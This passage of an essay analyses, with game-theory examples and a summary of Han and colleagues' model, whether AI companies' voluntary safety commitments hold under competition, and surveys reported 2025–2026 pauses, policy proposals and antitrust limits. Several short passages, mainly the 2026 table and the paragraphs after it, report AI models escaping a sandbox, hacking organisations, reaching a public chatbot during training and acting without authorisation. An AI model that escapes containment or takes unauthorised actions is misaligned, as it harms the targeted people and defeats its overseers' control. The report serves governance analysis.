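Suppose each company promises to wait for as long as the other does. If Corvane secretly starts racing and Larkfield notices in time, Larkfield races too and Corvane earns 40. If Larkfield doesn't notice, Corvane earns 64. Corvane does better by waiting if Larkfield's chance of noticing is above about 58 per cent, so monitors could make the promise hold without a fine. But if each company wrongly believes that the other has started, both will race without breaking their promises.

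Suppose a company that promised to wait must pay a $15 billion penalty if it races. If its rival waits, racing now earns it $49 billion, slightly less than the $50 billion from waiting. But if it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because it earns $25 billion after the penalty and only $16 billion by waiting. The penalty must exceed $24 billion to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. If Larkfield alone accepts such a penalty, Corvane races and Larkfield earns $16 billion, less than if it had promised nothing. Larkfield's actual bond of $2.5 billion would be far too small in this race.

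Suppose Larkfield has a clear lead of a year. Whatever Corvane does, Larkfield can get $80 billion of the profit by racing or $75 billion by first spending two months on security. The most capable model is also the most dangerous, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if Larkfield races and 5 per cent if it waits. Racing earns $64 billion on average and waiting earns about $71 billion. Waiting remains the better choice as long as it costs Larkfield less than about $12.6 billion of the profit. Real leads are usually shorter than a year, though. According to the Associated Press, Dario Amodei says that American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months.

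One company's restraint can help the public even if its rival races. Suppose thieves have an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights of each company that races. The chance of at least one theft is 19 per cent if both companies race, and falls to 10 per cent if Larkfield waits. Waiting still costs Larkfield about $22.5 billion, because it earns $18 billion instead of $40.5 billion. But if a theft would cost the public $500 billion, Larkfield's restraint saves the public $45 billion on average.

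So the second step of the sceptical argument holds for only some dangers. If one careless company sells a dangerous model, its rivals' caution achieves little. But each company that protects its weights leaves thieves one fewer target. Larkfield's promise is about theft, so it is worth keeping even if Corvane races, although keeping it still costs Larkfield money.

### A model of voluntary commitments

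*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar race mathematically. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster. If they finish together, they share the prize. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The players belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than work out the best strategy.

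What happens depends on the risk of disaster. When unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, there are three cases:

- Below about 33 per cent, the developers do better as a group if they all take the risk, and they do.
- Between about 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.
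- Above about 78 per cent, taking the risk doesn't pay even for one developer alone, so they are safe anyway.

A regulator could punish every unsafe developer, but this would also discourage risks that are worth taking. In Han and colleagues' model, developers can instead agree to be safe before they start. A developer that agrees and then cheats can be slowed down as punishment, while one that refuses to agree can race freely.

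With this option, players in the low-risk case mostly take the risk rather than commit. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful players commit, keep their word with others who commit, race against everyone else and punish cheats. Their promise is conditional, like the one that held between Larkfield and Corvane when each could see what the other was doing.

Safety improves most when punishing a cheat slows the punisher much less than the cheat. If it slows both equally, some players make promises and break them. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, but halving its penalty made punishment less effective in the middle range.

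The model has only two competitors in each race and assumes that they find out about cheating. Han and colleagues say the original race gives broadly similar results with more players, but they left commitments among larger groups for later work. In the model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk. That fits a failed product, but a catastrophe would hurt rivals and the public too, and few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of one just because developers gained on average.

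Han and colleagues argue that nobody knows how risky a new technology is until people use it widely, so letting developers choose whether to commit is safer than punishing all of them. But in their model, developers learn by copying the winners of many races, and there may be only one race to build the most powerful AI. AI developers also can't lawfully slow down a rival that breaks its word. The model supports penalties for broken promises, but it doesn't show that today's promises, most of which have no penalties, will hold.

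### Three replies to the sceptics

Amodei's main reply is that good practices spread through competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

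Mowshowitz likes the hiring trick but suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, along with a race to be responsible.

The record partly supports Amodei. Eleven companies copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework, and Altman matched its pledge to admit embedded evaluators. But the copied commitments are often weaker. Several frameworks contain competitor clauses, and OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than Altman promised.

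Another reply is that companies have little reason to break promises about procedure. Publishing a risk report or letting in an assessor doesn't stop a training run, so a company can keep such promises while rivals race. Sam Bowman offers a related defence, that outsiders can check more of Anthropic's new commitments. The weakness is that these promises are easy to keep because they rarely prevent anything.

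Larkfield's promise can set it back less than a pause would, because the company can prepare for it. Larkfield plans large runs about nine months ahead, so if it starts improving its security then, Tidewell may be able to approve the computers before the run is due. The promise becomes a serious setback only if Larkfield starts the work too late or if no one can meet the security standard.

The last reply is that even a broken promise can warn the public. Williams and Freund made a version of this argument about Anthropic's promise to pause. A warning helps only if people act on it. Anthropic drew a lot of criticism when it withdrew the promise in February 2026, but at the end of November federal legislation was still largely stalled.

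### What happened in 2025 and 2026

A written promise seems to have slowed one release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to go on sale, rivals were hurrying out their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for thorough tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The company's scaling policy had anticipated such a case, but the delay lasted only a few days.

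The pauses of 2026 were longer, and no company presented them as carrying out an earlier promise.

| Restraint in 2026 | What prompted it | What kind of decision it was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training in August | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment | Response to an incident |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments in August | A review of security after its models had hacked three organisations | Response to incidents |
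| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | A series of security incidents | Response to incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Discretion, based on tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining from November to January | A wish for better security and alignment | Discretion |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported OpenAI's August pause and its shift of resources to safety. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic described its own several-week pause of riskier training environments in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

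An agent reached a public chatbot during a training task in one of the incidents behind the September pause, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because the company had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

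Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting case because Amodei said no incident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) lists what the company did with the time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also continued smaller research projects, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay.

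#### Did rivals follow?

No company promised to match a rival's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay in November, OpenAI published a proposal for industry standards but did not announce a delay of its own.

The companies that paused also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

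#### What the pauses tell us

In the basic game, neither company ever waits, which is too pessimistic about short delays. If one developer leads another by three months, a six-week delay gives up half of that lead, and Anthropic still chose to wait.

But most of these pauses were also in the company's own interest. A company whose models attack other people's computers risks lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's delay protects its weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while rivals carried on.

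Investors' reactions are hard to read as well. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

The pauses are also weak evidence about commitments, because the companies had not promised to pause. Altman and Amodei were equally free to continue, so their decisions do not show whether a company would keep a promise under pressure.

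### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do outside their assigned task. He warned that powerful misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months, and argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

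He proposed that every frontier developer have embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree, with government help, to limit the pace of progress, and that an understanding with China follow later. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily.

In the second essay, on 30 November, he set out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
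- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one.
- Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend this period.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

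UA.News reports that Amodei thinks only a law can secure wide compliance. He had earlier worried about how long laws take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the living tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. That is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require, which gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone than when its rivals must do the same.

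Anthropic's prospectus makes slower development depend on the rest of the industry and says that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, according to TheZvi. He writes that Anthropic has also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. A company with obligations that large can pause for six weeks, but a two-year pause might ruin it.

#### What critics suspect

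Some critics think that Anthropic wants rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Since 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused it of using fear to achieve this. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including how far it would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

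Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei gives officials the power to stop AI development without explaining who would control them. This is a fair question about the regulator's powers, but it doesn't help a careful company that has to compete with a careless one.

### OpenAI's answer

In OpenAI's reply, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is that limits, which can change over time, should be placed on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

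OpenAI had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards, and its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared standards would let a cautious developer continue without losing ground to a less cautious one.

To decide when a model reaches a threshold, they suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that different developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. If perplexity were the trigger, a developer could argue about how to calculate it, as with METR's time horizons.

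Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". It is closer to a statement of values than a commitment, because nobody could tell on a given day whether OpenAI was keeping it. They don't say who would enforce limits or what governments would do.

OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year.

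### Washington and Beijing

Few governments have offered to enforce such limits. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

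Trump's voluntary accord of 29 September did not change this, because it obliges nobody to slow down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Republicans in Congress have followed Trump and done little to pass binding rules. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law. But the president can veto one, and an override needs two-thirds of each house.

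### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If Congress won't act, the developers could try to make their own agreement. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui adds that consensus could be hard to reach. Antitrust law, which protects competition, is another obstacle.

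The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. That covers agreements to fix prices and agreements to produce less, and a pact to train fewer models, or train them later, could look like the latter. Companies that break the law can face heavy fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, rejecting the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Developers that said they had to stop competing because racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

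Agreements to delay a technology have also led to antitrust charges. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year without admitting it. A judge might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because it would delay the dangerous product rather than the safety equipment, but the companies would still be taking a serious legal risk.

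Amodei acknowledged this in his first essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The companies do have several options with less risk:

- Each company can decide on its own to slow down and publish its reasons.
- They can lobby together for a law that binds all of them.
- They can develop common tests and share warnings about security threats, which is easier to defend than agreeing on when to train or release a model.
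- They can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would sue over a planned agreement.
- They can ask Congress for an exemption. Encouragement from the White House is not enough.

Antitrust law also makes conditional promises harder to use, because they work best when each company can see what the others are doing, and rivals that exchange training plans may be giving a court evidence of collusion. An outside monitor could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without passing on dates or plans. Even a public offer to pause if a rival does the same carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that invited competitors to collude, mostly over prices.

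Larkfield's founders therefore leave their security rule unconditional, because protecting their own weights reduces the risk of theft whatever Corvane does. They would also like to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but they could lose their place at the frontier if they did so alone. So they publish a promise to start waiting on the day a law requires it of every frontier developer, and to lobby for that law until then. The promise to obey the law adds almost nothing, but outsiders can test the promise to lobby if Larkfield publishes what it tells legislators.
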